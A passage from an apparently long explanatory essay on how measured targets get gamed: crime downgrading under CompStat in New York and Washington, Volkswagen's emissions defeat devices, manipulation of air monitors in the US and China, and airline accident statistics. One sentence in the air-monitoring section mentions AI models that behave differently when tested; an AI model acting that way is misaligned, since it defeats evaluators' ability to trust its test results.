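Funding for surveillance is also at risk. *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (Bukhari, 2026) lists funding gaps among the threats to eradication, and GPEI has said that lower donor support would create new difficulties. If cuts lead to fewer hospital visits and fewer samples, the first effect on the published figures will be a fall in reported polio cases. The non-polio rate should fall too, which would show that the drop in cases reflected weaker surveillance.

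## Homicide counts and other recorded crime under CompStat policing

Police officers, like polio workers, produce the figures their superiors use to judge them. The goal is for fewer people to suffer crime, and the usual proxy is the number of crimes the police record. A commander can lower that number by preventing crimes or by having officers record fewer of them. Commanders are under the same pressure to reduce homicides as thefts and assaults, but homicides are much harder to leave out of the count.

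### How CompStat works

CompStat (short for "compare statistics") is a police management system that began in New York in 1994 under Police Commissioner William Bratton. Analysts compile current figures for each precinct, mainly on *index crimes*, the serious offences such as murder, robbery and burglary that make up the headline crime rate. At weekly meetings, senior officers "grill precinct commanders about crime on their watch", in the words of City Journal's *Compstat and Its Enemies*, which defends the system.

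*Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) quotes a retired officer who recalled that commanders under CompStat "lived in mortal fear of being embarrassed or removed from command". By 2011, 79 per cent of the 166 American police agencies that answered a survey were using CompStat. New York's police department was by then publicizing a fall of almost 80 per cent in index crime since 1990.

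Commanders were therefore under strong pressure, and they had a lot of freedom in how they responded, because their own precincts wrote the reports behind the figures they were held accountable for.

### From a stolen laptop to a statistic

Suppose a thief in New York takes a laptop worth $1,200. Stealing property worth more than $1,000 is grand larceny, which is an index crime. The theft can drop out of the index at several points:

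1. The victim may not call the police, especially if she expects them to do nothing.
2. The officer may not take a report. Some retired officers said colleagues told victims that they had to come to the station to report a crime. Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer who secretly recorded his superiors, caught them telling whole shifts not to take robbery reports from victims who wouldn't return to the station.
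3. The officer may write the report in a way that makes the crime look smaller. Some larcenies became "lost property", and officers lowered the value of stolen goods to keep a theft below the threshold for grand larceny.
4. A supervisor in the same precinct may ask for a lesser category. One retired officer remembered a commander "suggesting" that a burglary was a criminal trespass. Another saw a robbery split into a larceny and an assault, both misdemeanours.
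5. A detective may reclassify the crime later in a follow-up report.

Some of these changes are honest. The victim may find the laptop under a car seat, or a video may show that the crime did not happen as she described it. Measuring gaming therefore requires comparing each report with what happened, as well as counting the reclassified reports.

### What retired officers reported

In March 2012 Eterno and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 4,069 retired New York officers, and 1,962 replied. They analyzed the answers of 1,770 who had retired since 1981. They asked the officers whether they personally knew of any crime report changed to make the numbers look better, and asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how much pressure precinct staff had felt.

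| Year of retirement | Knew of changed reports | Pressure to downgrade index crimes | Pressure to report accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | 30.3% | 3.77 | 5.25 |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% | 4.16 | 5.75 |
| 2002–2012 | 55.5% | 5.63 | 5.28 |

Officers were already altering reports before CompStat. Those who retired in its first eight years were only slightly more likely to know of altered reports than those who retired before it, and they felt slightly more pressure to report accurately. Knowledge of altered reports was much more common among those who retired later. Eterno and colleagues suggest that CompStat may have worked well at first and turned into a numbers game once real reductions in crime became harder to achieve. Pressure to obey legal and constitutional rules, which no index counted, was also lowest among the officers who retired most recently.

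The years in the table are when officers retired, not when reports were changed. All officers who retired in 1994 or later were told to answer only about 1994 onwards. An officer who retired in 2010 had 16 years of CompStat to recall, compared with three for someone who retired in 1997, so longer exposure may explain part of the rise. It can't explain the difference from the earliest group, who could draw on their whole careers.

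The survey also counts officers who knew of altered reports, so it doesn't show how many reports were altered. An officer could answer "yes" because of one incident or something a colleague had said, though 245 of the 860 officers in the latest group reported five or more instances. Each extra point of perceived pressure to downgrade crimes was associated with 36 per cent higher odds of knowing about altered reports. But the same officer gave both answers, and a retired officer with a grievance might exaggerate both.

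### The 2013 review

According to ABC7 New York, Commissioner Raymond Kelly dismissed an earlier survey by Eterno and Silverman in which more than 80 retired officers ranked captain or above reported unethical manipulation. But pressure grew, partly because of that research and Schoolcraft's recordings, and in early 2011 Kelly asked three former federal prosecutors to review how the department audited its crime reports. Two of them completed the work after the third died (Morganteen, 2013).

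The Crime Reporting Review Committee studied the department's audits from 2009 to 2011 and called the auditing programme "robust" and "professional", according to DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013). But in a passage that Eterno and colleagues quote, the committee wrote that "egregious" errors had persisted in some precincts even though supervisors checked every report. It said this might mean that nobody was checking properly or, "in the worst light", that supervisors were "complicit in the downgrading". The committee recommended outside review of the audits and more accountability for supervisors responsible for egregious errors, and Kelly said the department would embrace its recommendations.

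The committee provided only a limited independent check. Kelly had chosen its members, and they reviewed the auditing system without examining the written crime reports. In 2005 the head of a city commission on police corruption had asked to see such reports. The department refused, the mayor backed it, and the commission's head resigned.

### Checks from outside the police

Bratton answered the critics by comparing crimes that are easy to downgrade with harder ones. The Society Pages reproduces his figures, which run from 1993 to about 2009. Car thefts fell by 90 per cent. Owners have a reason to insist on a police report, because they need one to claim on their insurance. Homicides fell by 76 per cent, from 1,951 to 471. Grand larceny, which an officer can downgrade by lowering the value of the stolen goods, fell by only about 55 per cent. It should have fallen the most if downgrading had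 caused most of the decline.

This is good evidence that crime really fell, but it doesn't show that the larceny figure was accurate. Suppose officers hid no larcenies in 1993 and one in five in 2009. For every 100 larcenies in 1993, the police would have recorded 45 in 2009, but about 56 would have taken place. The gaming would have made a real fall of 44 per cent look like a fall of 55 per cent.

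Bratton had a reputation to defend, but the criminologist Franklin Zimring checked the city's figures against insurance, health and victim data and found that much of the fall in crime was real. Surveys of crime victims bypass the officials who keep the records, as household surveys of vaccination do. The sociologist Jay Livingston found that survey data on burglary in New York also seemed to support Bratton.

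Assault is the exception. Eterno and colleagues report that visits to the city's emergency rooms for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline in assaults. Visits for assaults with firearms rose from 224 to 514. These firearm figures look far too low for a city that had 471 homicides in 2009, so the hospital data were probably incomplete, and some of the rise may come from better recording. Still, a near doubling in visits is hard to reconcile with a large fall in assaults, so police counts of assaults are less trustworthy than their counts of car thefts.

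### Why a killing is harder to hide

A homicide usually leaves a body, which people outside the police have to deal with. In the United States, a medical examiner or coroner, who usually doesn't answer to the police chief, investigates the death and rules on whether it was natural, an accident, a suicide or a homicide. That ruling goes on a death certificate, and health departments count the certificates separately from the police. Relatives, hospital staff and reporters may also know about the death. A commander who wanted to hide a murder would therefore need help from people who gain nothing from a lower crime rate, whereas hiding a stolen laptop takes only one cooperative officer.

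The two counts may not match exactly. Even two figures based on crime reports can differ. For 2025, the police website in Washington, D.C., listed 126 homicides and the FBI's system listed 116. Both are correct under their own rules, according to *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026). For instance, the police use the date of the report, while the FBI uses the date of the crime. Such differences matter less if the rules stay the same from year to year.

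Homicide counts also have weaknesses. When a body is found in a river or someone falls from a window, the medical examiner may be unsure whether the death was a homicide, and a police department under pressure could encourage the examiner to leave it classified as "undetermined". An auditor could check for this by looking at whether undetermined deaths had risen as homicides fell.

Medical care also affects the homicide count. If 20 of 100 people shot would have died, and better surgery saves five of them, homicides fall by a quarter even though just as many people are shot. Saving those lives improves part of what people care about, but the city is no less violent.

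Comparing killings with other violent crimes is an unreliable way to detect such a change, because the other crimes are easier to misreport. The Council on Criminal Justice, a research organization, found that violent crime in Washington was 38 per cent more lethal in 2024 than in 2018, according to Fox News' *DC violence has grown far more deadly, despite Dems claiming 30-year low*. Attacks may have become deadlier, but measured lethality would also rise if the police were recording fewer of the attacks that people survived.

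Homicide is also a small part of the harm that crime does. Washington's police recorded 2,473 violent crimes in 2025, about 5 per cent of them homicides. A department that cared only about its homicide count could neglect burglary, domestic abuse and other crimes that seldom kill.

### Whether CompStat reduced killing

Killings in New York clearly fell, but the cause is disputed. Bratton and some researchers credit the police, and CompStat in particular, with most of the decline. Others think policing had a smaller effect. CompStat began alongside other police reforms, and crime was falling in much of the United States in the 1990s, so comparing New York before and after 1994 can't isolate CompStat's effect.

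The homicide count kept tracking the number of people killed while commanders' careers depended on crime figures. As with child deaths, the count's accuracy did not depend on whether the program, in this case CompStat, saved lives.

### The inquiries in Washington, D.C.

Washington's police adopted parts of CompStat from 2002. In August 2025 President Trump declared a crime emergency in the city, placed its police under federal control and sent in the National Guard, while the city's figures showed crime falling steeply. The D.C. Criminal Justice Coordinating Council's *2008-2025 Violent Crime Trends* reports 5,336 recorded violent crimes in 2023, 3,467 in 2024 and 2,473 in 2025, a fall of 54 per cent in two years. Whether the police had manipulated those figures became a partisan question.

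The department's public daily report covers only nine kinds of serious crime. *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, includes testimony from a commander about a shooting that hit nobody. He had reported it as an assault with a dangerous weapon, one of the nine, but a superior told him it was "endangerment with a firearm", which the daily report leaves out. The practice seems to have begun before Pamela Smith, the police chief at the time, took over. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, cites court depositions about officers who in 2018 and 2019 recorded thefts as "taking property without right" because the public report did not track that category.

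The Republican staff concluded that Smith had cared more about lowering the statistics than about lowering crime. Five days later the committee's Democratic staff reached nearly the opposite conclusion from interviews with the same eight commanders. House Oversight Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) reports that all eight said crime really had fallen since 2023, including the commander who described the shooting, who said, "I've lived that." Another commander pointed out that his district would lose officers if it hid crimes, because the chief moved resources to where the figures were worst. That gives commanders some reason to report crime accurately, though evidently it isn't always enough to make them do so.

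The two accounts are compatible, because a department can exaggerate a real fall in crime. Two other inquiries found more misreporting than the Democrats allowed for. Fox News' *DC police accused of manipulating crime stats* reports that federal prosecutors reviewed nearly 6,000 crime reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney, said that misclassification had made crime look "artificially lower" but did not justify criminal charges. According to The Washington Times (2026), the police department's own report found that senior officers had reclassified hundreds of thefts, burglaries, assaults and other crimes, and 13 officials faced possible dismissal.

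Recorded violent crimes in D.C. fell by nearly 2,900 between 2023 and 2025. Reclassification could explain part of that fall but probably not most of it, because it involved hundreds of crimes, including thefts and burglaries, which the violent total excludes. Homicides also fell every year after 2023, and NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* calls homicide perhaps the hardest crime to conceal.

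In an inquiry published in July 2026, the inspector general examined whether the department had a way to catch false reports. Until about 2013, a unit outside the patrol chain of command checked that each crime's category matched the officer's description of it, and could send reports back. The department closed the unit and never replaced it. Its newer computer system let authorized users change the category of an approved report without alerting the officer who wrote it. The system logged these changes, but nobody routinely read the logs. AP's *Washington crime stats system experienced a systemic breakdown of internal controls* (2026) notes that the inspector general did not report fraud or intent. That is weak reassurance, because the inspector general did not set out to test whether past figures were accurate, and some staff interviewed for the inquiry said supervisors had influenced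 categories to fit the trends they wanted.

In the first half of 2026, homicides in Washington were 41 per cent lower than a year earlier, while aggravated assaults were 45 per cent higher and gun assaults 13 per cent higher, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime in Washington, DC* (2026). Assaults may have become more common. But officers who knew that investigators were watching may also have stopped downgrading them, and the rise would then partly reflect more honest recording, as did the fall in Nigeria's polio indicator after reviewers began rechecking cases. The city's health department publishes data on emergency-room visits for gunshot injuries, which could help to show whether gun assaults actually rose.

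The police agreed to restore independent review of crime reports and aimed to have it fully running by the start of 2027. They declined the inspector general's recommendation to compare emergency calls with the crime reports that follow, arguing that a call operator's first description is often wrong. The inspector general asked them to reconsider. Reviewers who see only the written reports can't find crimes that nobody wrote up. In August 2025, a police supervisor who thought three calls concerned the same event had told a dispatcher to log them under one number. The dispatcher questioned this, and the calls turned out to concern three separate burglaries.

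## Air measured outdoors and exhaust measured in the laboratory

A police officer can lower a crime figure by classifying a crime differently. Air pollution figures are harder to game this way because they come from instruments, but people still decide when and where the instruments take readings. Governments have set targets for the exhaust of new cars in laboratory tests and for pollution in the outdoor air at monitoring stations. Both kinds of target are meant to help people breathe cleaner air and stay healthier.

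### A test that a car can recognize

In the laboratory, the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn while it stays in place. A driver follows a *driving cycle*, a fixed pattern of speeds meant to imitate ordinary traffic. The main American cycle lasts 31 minutes and covers 17.8 kilometres at an average of 34 km/h. Regulators publish the cycle and test conditions so that any laboratory can repeat the test and every manufacturer faces the same one, but this also tells manufacturers in advance exactly what driving will be tested.

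Makers of diesel cars had a reason to use that knowledge. Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are harmful to breathe. To remove them, some cars use a catalyst that traps the NOx but needs extra fuel every few minutes to clear itself. Others inject a urea solution that the owner has to refill. A car that removed NOx properly only during the test would pass and be cheaper to run.

Volkswagen built cars that recognized emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, worked out the method from the engine software. When the engine started, the software went into a clean test mode as long as temperatures and air pressure were within wide limits. It then compared the distance travelled at each moment with stored bands that fitted the official driving cycles, and switched to a dirtier mode once the car had strayed outside every band.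 In later versions, turning the steering wheel by more than 20 degrees also ruled out a test for some of the bands, because a car on laboratory rollers doesn't need to be steered. If the software mistook an ordinary trip for a test, the car ran clean for a while, but mistaking a test for an ordinary trip could have revealed the higher emissions.

Contag and colleagues searched 926 versions of engine software and found a potential *defeat device*, the legal term for such a mechanism, in 406 of them. The idea predates Volkswagen's software. In the early 1990s, when laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, General Motors sold Cadillacs that polluted more with it on.

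A manufacturer can also exploit a fixed test without writing code that detects it. American law lets a car reduce its exhaust cleaning when necessary to protect the vehicle from damage, and European law has similar exceptions. Suppose the laboratory is always at about 20°C, and a manufacturer reduces the cleaning whenever the air is colder than 15°C, saying that cold exhaust harms the engine. The car would pass every test but pollute more in winter. Whether this is lawful depends on whether the engine really needs the protection, which an outsider can't easily judge.

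### What the road tests found

Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of three diesel cars with portable equipment while driving them around California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) compares the results with the American limit of about 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, also went through the official test at a California state laboratory.

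| Car | NOx in the laboratory (g/km) | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads |

The road tests began with warm engines, while part of the laboratory test uses a cold one, so the cars should have been cleaner on the road. Hard driving doesn't explain the gap either, because Car B averaged six times the limit on a journey of nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on motorways, between California and Washington State. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalizing from three cars, but in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of evading its tests.

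The British, German and French governments then tested almost 150 diesel models in real-world conditions. About 90 per cent exceeded the NOx limit that they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to the University of Michigan. Many manufacturers were open about what their cars were doing and claimed that the legal exceptions covered it.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), the research organization that had commissioned the West Virginia tests, later reviewed 1,400 tests that government authorities had run under controlled conditions. It judged NOx levels suspicious, meaning higher than it would expect from a properly working engine, in 85 per cent of the tests on cars built to the EU's Euro 5 standard and 77 per cent of those on early Euro 6 cars. ICCT (2025) put the number of vehicles with suspicious emissions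 at 16 million. A suspicious NOx level is weaker evidence than finding the code.

These discrepancies add up to Goodhart drift over many years. The EU cut its NOx limit for diesel cars in steps from 500 to 80 milligrams per kilometre, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and new models kept passing. The laboratory test was still the same half-hour on rollers. But ICCT's *Determination of real-world emissions from passenger vehicles using remote sensing data* (2018) reports that roadside instruments, which measure the exhaust of passing cars, recorded almost no fall in diesel NOx between Euro 2 and Euro 5 cars.

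### Testing on the road

In 2017 the EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test and a second test, run on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Traffic, hills and weather vary between drives, so the software has no fixed pattern to match.

Diesel NOx then fell sharply. TU Dresden (2025) studied roadside measurements taken across Europe between 2013 and 2023, and credits the road test with bringing diesel cars into line with the rules. NOx from the newest diesels is so low that *Detected or not?* (Yang, Rushton and Tate, 2025) investigated whether roadside instruments can still detect it reliably. In official checks, the Joint Research Centre found no car that failed the standard laboratory or road tests in 2023, and every group of cars in the 2025 programme of Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency passed. The roadside results are stronger evidence than these passes, because cars used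 to pass official tests while polluting heavily on the road.

### Official and real fuel use

The laboratory test also produces each car's official figure for carbon dioxide (CO2), which rises and falls with fuel use. The EU bases each manufacturer's CO2 targets for new cars on these figures. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, report that real emissions exceeded the official figure by 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37 per cent for those registered in 2016. The more realistic laboratory test cut the gap to about 8 per cent in 2018, according to fuel records that drivers enter on a German website, but the gap has been growing again since.

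Since 2021 new cars in the EU have had to carry a device that records how much fuel they use and how far they drive. Garages and inspectors collect the readings, and the latest dataset from the European Environment Agency covers 9.9 million vehicles. In these readings, ordinary petrol, diesel and hybrid cars registered in 2021 used 18 per cent more fuel on the road than in the laboratory test, and those registered in 2023 used 19 per cent more. Drivers' own records show a gap of only 11 to 12 per cent for those years. The two groups of drivers differ, which limits the comparison, but there is no sign so far that manufacturers have set the devices to record too little fuel.

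The largest gap is for plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that the owner can charge. Their official figure depends on an assumption about how much of their driving is electric. In a simplified example, a car emits 160 grams per kilometre on petrol and nothing on its battery. If the rules assume that 85 per cent of its driving is electric, its official figure is 24 grams. If the owner seldom charges it and only 10 per cent of its driving is electric, it emits 144 grams. The manufacturer gets credit for electric driving that never happens, even though nobody has cheated.

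The real averages are close to this. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the clean-transport campaign group T&E, uses EU data to put average emissions from plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 at 145 grams on the road, compared with 24 grams officially. By Díaz and colleagues' figures, the gap had already widened from 265 per cent for those registered in 2021 to 401 per cent for those registered in 2023. Plug-in hybrids still save some fuel. *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025) estimates that petrol plug-in hybrids emit 131 grams on average and ordinary petrol cars 166 grams.

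Between 2018 and 2023 the official average emissions of all new cars fell by 28 per cent, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15 per cent. Excluding fully electric cars, the official figure fell by 16 per cent and real emissions by 1 per cent. Almost all of the real improvement that followed the target therefore came from sales of fully electric cars.

Road testing reduced NOx, but recording fuel use on the road has not closed the CO2 gap. A likely reason is that a car must pass the road test for NOx before the manufacturer can sell it, while the CO2 targets still depend only on laboratory figures. EU law required the Commission to assess by 2026 whether it could use the recorded data to adjust manufacturers' results from 2030. The EU also plans to make the assumption about electric driving more realistic in 2027. T&E reported in autumn 2026 that carmakers were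 lobbying to cancel that change.

### What an outdoor monitor takes in

A typical outdoor monitor draws air through a filter for 24 hours, and a laboratory then measures the particles caught on it. The usual measures are PM10, for particles up to 10 micrometres across, and PM2.5, for those up to 2.5 micrometres. Both include particles from any source, whether a diesel car, a steelworks or a wood stove. A car that emits little in a laboratory emissions test but a lot on the street can't lower the reading, because the monitor samples the air that people nearby are breathing.

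US counties are under considerable pressure to lower these readings, because those that break the federal standard face stricter rules for their factories and may lose federal money for roads. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) cites an estimate that counties' noncompliance costs manufacturers about $20 billion a year in revenue. Counties with particle monitors contain more than 70 per cent of the US population.

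Satellite measurements around the American monitors show that particle pollution fell by an average of 1.5 per cent a year from 2001 to 2013, or about 17 per cent in all. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) reports that satellites also recorded a decline in China between 2011 and 2016, a period in which the central government launched what it called a war on pollution. No penalty or promotion depended on the satellite figures, so these improvements are probably real, although the trends alone don't show that the targets caused them.

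The effect on health is harder to check. Death certificates may list a heart attack or pneumonia but seldom polluted air, so researchers use pollution levels to estimate how many deaths the pollution caused. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, cite a WHO estimate of 656,000 premature deaths a year in China. Cleaner air should mean fewer such deaths, but we can't use an estimate based on monitor readings to check whether those readings were falsified. Child mortality is easier to check in this respect because mothers can report each death.

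### One day in six

Monitoring particles at an American site costs about $41,000 a year if done daily and about $21,000 if done every sixth day. The EPA lets many sites use the cheaper schedule and publishes the dates before the year begins, so local governments and factories know which days will be monitored.

Zou used satellite data to compare the air around sites that monitored one day in six on monitored and unmonitored days. Hardly anything else in the weather or the economy follows a six-day cycle, so other causes are unlikely to explain a difference. Around 1,193 such sites, the air was on average 1.6 per cent cleaner on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent if the county's PM2.5 had been above the annual standard in the previous month, and disappeared if the air had recently been well within it. After a site closed, the air was no longer cleaner on the days when the national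 calendar would have required monitoring. There was also no gap between those calendar days and other days around sites that monitored every day.

Local governments probably contributed to this. When they expect bad air, they issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and they were 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. People with asthma need these warnings just as much on the other five days.

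If the air is 1.6 per cent cleaner on monitored days, the official average understates pollution by about 1.3 per cent. This error is too small to affect the long-run trend much, but it is larger in the places closest to breaking the standard, where accuracy matters most.

A simpler way to keep bad air out of the record is to switch the monitor off, which works with any sampling schedule. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether more than 1,300 American monitors tended to stop working on days when the local government had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City collected samples 33 per cent less often on such days. Mu and colleagues found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

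### Blue-sky days

Chinese cities had more freedom to change the numbers. For years they measured their own air and sent the results to the central government, which judged local officials partly by the number of "blue-sky days". These were days when an air pollution index was 100 or lower. A city got full marks for air quality if 85 per cent of its days qualified.

Ghanem and Zhang looked for false reports in daily figures from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. Pollution varies smoothly, so a city should have about as many days just above the cut-off as just below it. If officials lower the figures for days just above it, the number of days will drop suddenly at the cut-off. About half the cities had such a break in their PM10 figures, but not in their figures for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day qualified. Closing factories for an afternoon could produce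 extra days below the cut-off, but it would be unlikely to produce such a sharp break, because nobody can control a city's air that precisely. Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence only suggestive, because they had no second measurement of the same air. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* found a similar break in the index for 37 large cities.

A city could also change its readings by moving its monitors. The New Republic's *Is Beijing Fudging Its Pollution Numbers?* describes an analysis which found that 38 of Beijing's blue-sky days in 2006 would not have counted if the city had kept its old monitoring stations. A Beijing official called this a misunderstanding.

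From 2012 the central government began to connect the stations to a network that sent it readings in real time. Greenstone and colleagues studied 654 stations in 123 cities, which joined on different dates. As soon as a city joined, its reported PM10 jumped by an average of 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about a third of the average level reported afterwards. The instruments for PM10 stayed the same and satellite data showed no jump in pollution, so the cities had apparently been underreporting. Greenstone and colleagues also examined 74 of the cities individually and found clear signs of underreporting in 33.

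Automatic reporting made it harder to edit a reading but didn't stop people from altering the air that reached the instruments. Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low. Elsewhere, workers sprayed water near the sensors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes both methods and examines the central government's response, which was to put six private firms in charge of the stations in 2016.

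The central government chose and paid these firms, but they also sold equipment and services to cities. After the change, the probability that a city had given a contract to the firm that ran the city's monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from 12.5 per cent. It rose only in cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted. After a city signed such a contract, the pollution reported by its stations fell but satellite measurements did not change, and inspectors took less action against polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that this collusion undid 65 to 130 per cent of the reform's benefit in the cities concerned.

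### Satellites as a check

The satellite figures in these studies come from NASA instruments that measure how much sunlight particles in the air block. They are a good independent check because local officials can't tamper with the instruments, as they can with a ground monitor by putting gauze in it, and because satellites cover places and days that ground monitors miss.

Satellites can't replace the monitors, though. A satellite measures the whole depth of the atmosphere, so it may count smoke far above the air people breathe. It averages over squares 10 kilometres wide, clouds block its view, and the one that Zou used passes over at about 10:30 each morning. A single reading is a poor measure of the air on one street on one day, but averages over hundreds of sites and many years can reveal a gap of 1.6 per cent. If regulators began to punish cities for the satellite figures, factories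 could delay their emissions until the afternoon.

### Resemblance, predictability and automation

Outdoor monitors come closer than the laboratory test to measuring what people breathe, and this seems to limit how much can be gained by polluting less only during measurement. Volkswagen's engineers could change the software to make one model appear roughly 30 to 70 times cleaner in the laboratory than it was on the road. To lower an outdoor reading honestly for a day, a county has to persuade many drivers and factories to pollute less, and this produced a difference of 1.6 per cent. But a more realistic measure can still be falsely reported, as shown by the third of Chinese PM10 that was missing from reports. Making the CO2 test more realistic helped for a time, but then the gap between test and road results began to grow again.

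Zou compared sites that all measured outdoor air and differed mainly in their schedules, so the comparison separates the effect of a predictable schedule from the effect of how closely a test resembles real conditions. Sites that monitored every day were perfectly predictable but showed no gap, because there was no unmonitored day on which to pollute more. Measurement therefore doesn't have to be a surprise if it is continuous. It also works if polluters can't tell when they are being measured, which is why the road test for diesel cars works. A fixed test fails with anything that can recognize it, including AI models that behave differently when tested. Choosing the monitoring days at random would also help, but only if the people who knew the dates had nothing to gain. In the United States, the local agencies that run the monitors are part of the governments that face the penalties.

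Of the three features, this one matters most when people respond to a measurement by changing when they pollute. Automation matters more when they respond by falsifying the numbers, and it greatly improved China's data. But some cities could still tamper with the instruments or win over the firms that maintained them, and satellite measurements of the same air revealed that the improvement there was false.

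## Airline accident rates and the separation of reporting from blame

The goal of airline safety is for passengers and crew to arrive alive. The usual proxies are the number of fatal accidents per million flights and the *death risk per boarding*, the chance that a passenger who boards a flight dies on it. Both measure outcomes, and an airline can't easily hide the loss of an aircraft with a hundred people aboard. Both have improved greatly, but fatal accidents are now too rare for airlines and regulators to use them to anticipate the next one. They therefore also rely on reports of near misses, which people can decide not to make.

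### The long decline and the latest figures

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the worldwide death risk per boarding in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024). They found one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017, and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022 (Fortune, 2025). The risk fell about 39-fold, roughly halving every decade. In the countries where flying is most dangerous, the risk also roughly halved in the latest period (AFP, 2024).

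Two organizations publish yearly counts of airline accidents: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines. ICAO counts only scheduled flights but includes accidents that seriously injure someone. IATA (2026) also counts charters and some other commercial flights, but leaves out accidents that cause neither a death nor major damage.

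| | ICAO 2024 | ICAO 2025 | IATA 2024 | IATA 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 95 | 85 | 54 | 51 |
| Fatal accidents | 10 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Deaths | 296 | 387 | 244 | 394 |

Fatal accidents fell by 60 per cent on one count and rose slightly on the other. Deaths rose on both, mainly because an Air India Boeing 787 crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad in June 2025. Flight Safety Foundation attributes 260 of the 387 deaths ICAO counted to that crash. Without it, ICAO's death toll would have fallen by more than half.

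Neither organization has published totals for 2026. The year's deadliest crash up to early December killed 69 people on a Colombian Air Force transport plane, but airline statistics leave out military flights. Civilian aircraft crashes killed 15 people in Colombia in January and 17 in the Democratic Republic of Congo in September. In March, two pilots died when their regional jet hit a fire truck while landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York.

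### Why a single year is weak evidence

IATA's average for 2021–2025 was six fatal accidents a year. If the risk stayed constant at that level and accidents happened independently, the yearly count would follow a *Poisson distribution*, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, here about 2.4. Chance alone would then produce between 2 and 11 fatal accidents in about 96 per cent of years. IATA (2025) counted eight in 2022, one in 2023 and seven in 2024.

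If the risk halves every decade and the number of flights stays the same, the expected count falls from 6 to about 5.6 in the first year. That drop of 0.4 is too small to detect against chance variation of 2.4. But two five-year totals a decade apart would be about 30 and 15, a difference more than twice its standard deviation. The comparison of five-year periods in IATA's report is therefore more useful. There was one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

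Even five years of accident data is far too little to judge a single airline's safety. At the recent world average, an airline with 100,000 flights a year would have a fatal accident about once every 56 years. If it cut corners on safety and doubled its risk, it would average one every 28 years, so its managers could retire long before the increase appeared in its accident record.

### Why a crash is hard to leave out

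A crash leaves wreckage and grieving families, and an airline has to report the loss of an aircraft to collect the insurance. Foreign governments also have a right to take part in the investigation under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the country where the accident happened leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed or built, or where the airline is based, may each appoint a representative, and a country whose citizens died may send an expert. After the Air India crash, for example, the United States had a right to join India's investigation because Boeing, an American company, built the aircraft.

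The count of minor accidents depends more on definitions than the count of fatal ones does. IATA includes a non-fatal accident if repairs cost more than $1 million or 10 per cent of the aircraft's value, whichever is lower. It has not raised the $1 million threshold since 2005, so inflation has gradually brought milder accidents into the count and made the improvement in safety look smaller than it was. IATA first counted 46 accidents for 2024, then 54 after revising its criteria, while the number of fatal accidents stayed at seven.

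Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires that any proceedings to assign blame be kept separate from it. A mechanic who forgot to tighten a bolt has less reason to hide it from an investigator who isn't trying to punish him. He may still have reason to fear the courts. In May 2026 a Paris appeal court found Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter over a crash in 2009.

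Countries count accidents more reliably than they explain them. IATA found that countries had completed only 63 per cent of the accident investigation reports they owed for 2019–2023, and only 19 per cent in Africa. An accident without a report still counts towards the accident rate, but other airlines can't learn from it.

### How a confidential report leads to a repair

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a dangerous incident, and the airline shared the lesson only with its own staff. That December a TWA flight crashed in similar circumstances. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* includes both events in the history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked NASA to run the system because the FAA recognized that its own role in punishing violations would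 discourage people from trusting it.

Suppose a pilot misreads a confusing chart and flies lower than she should:

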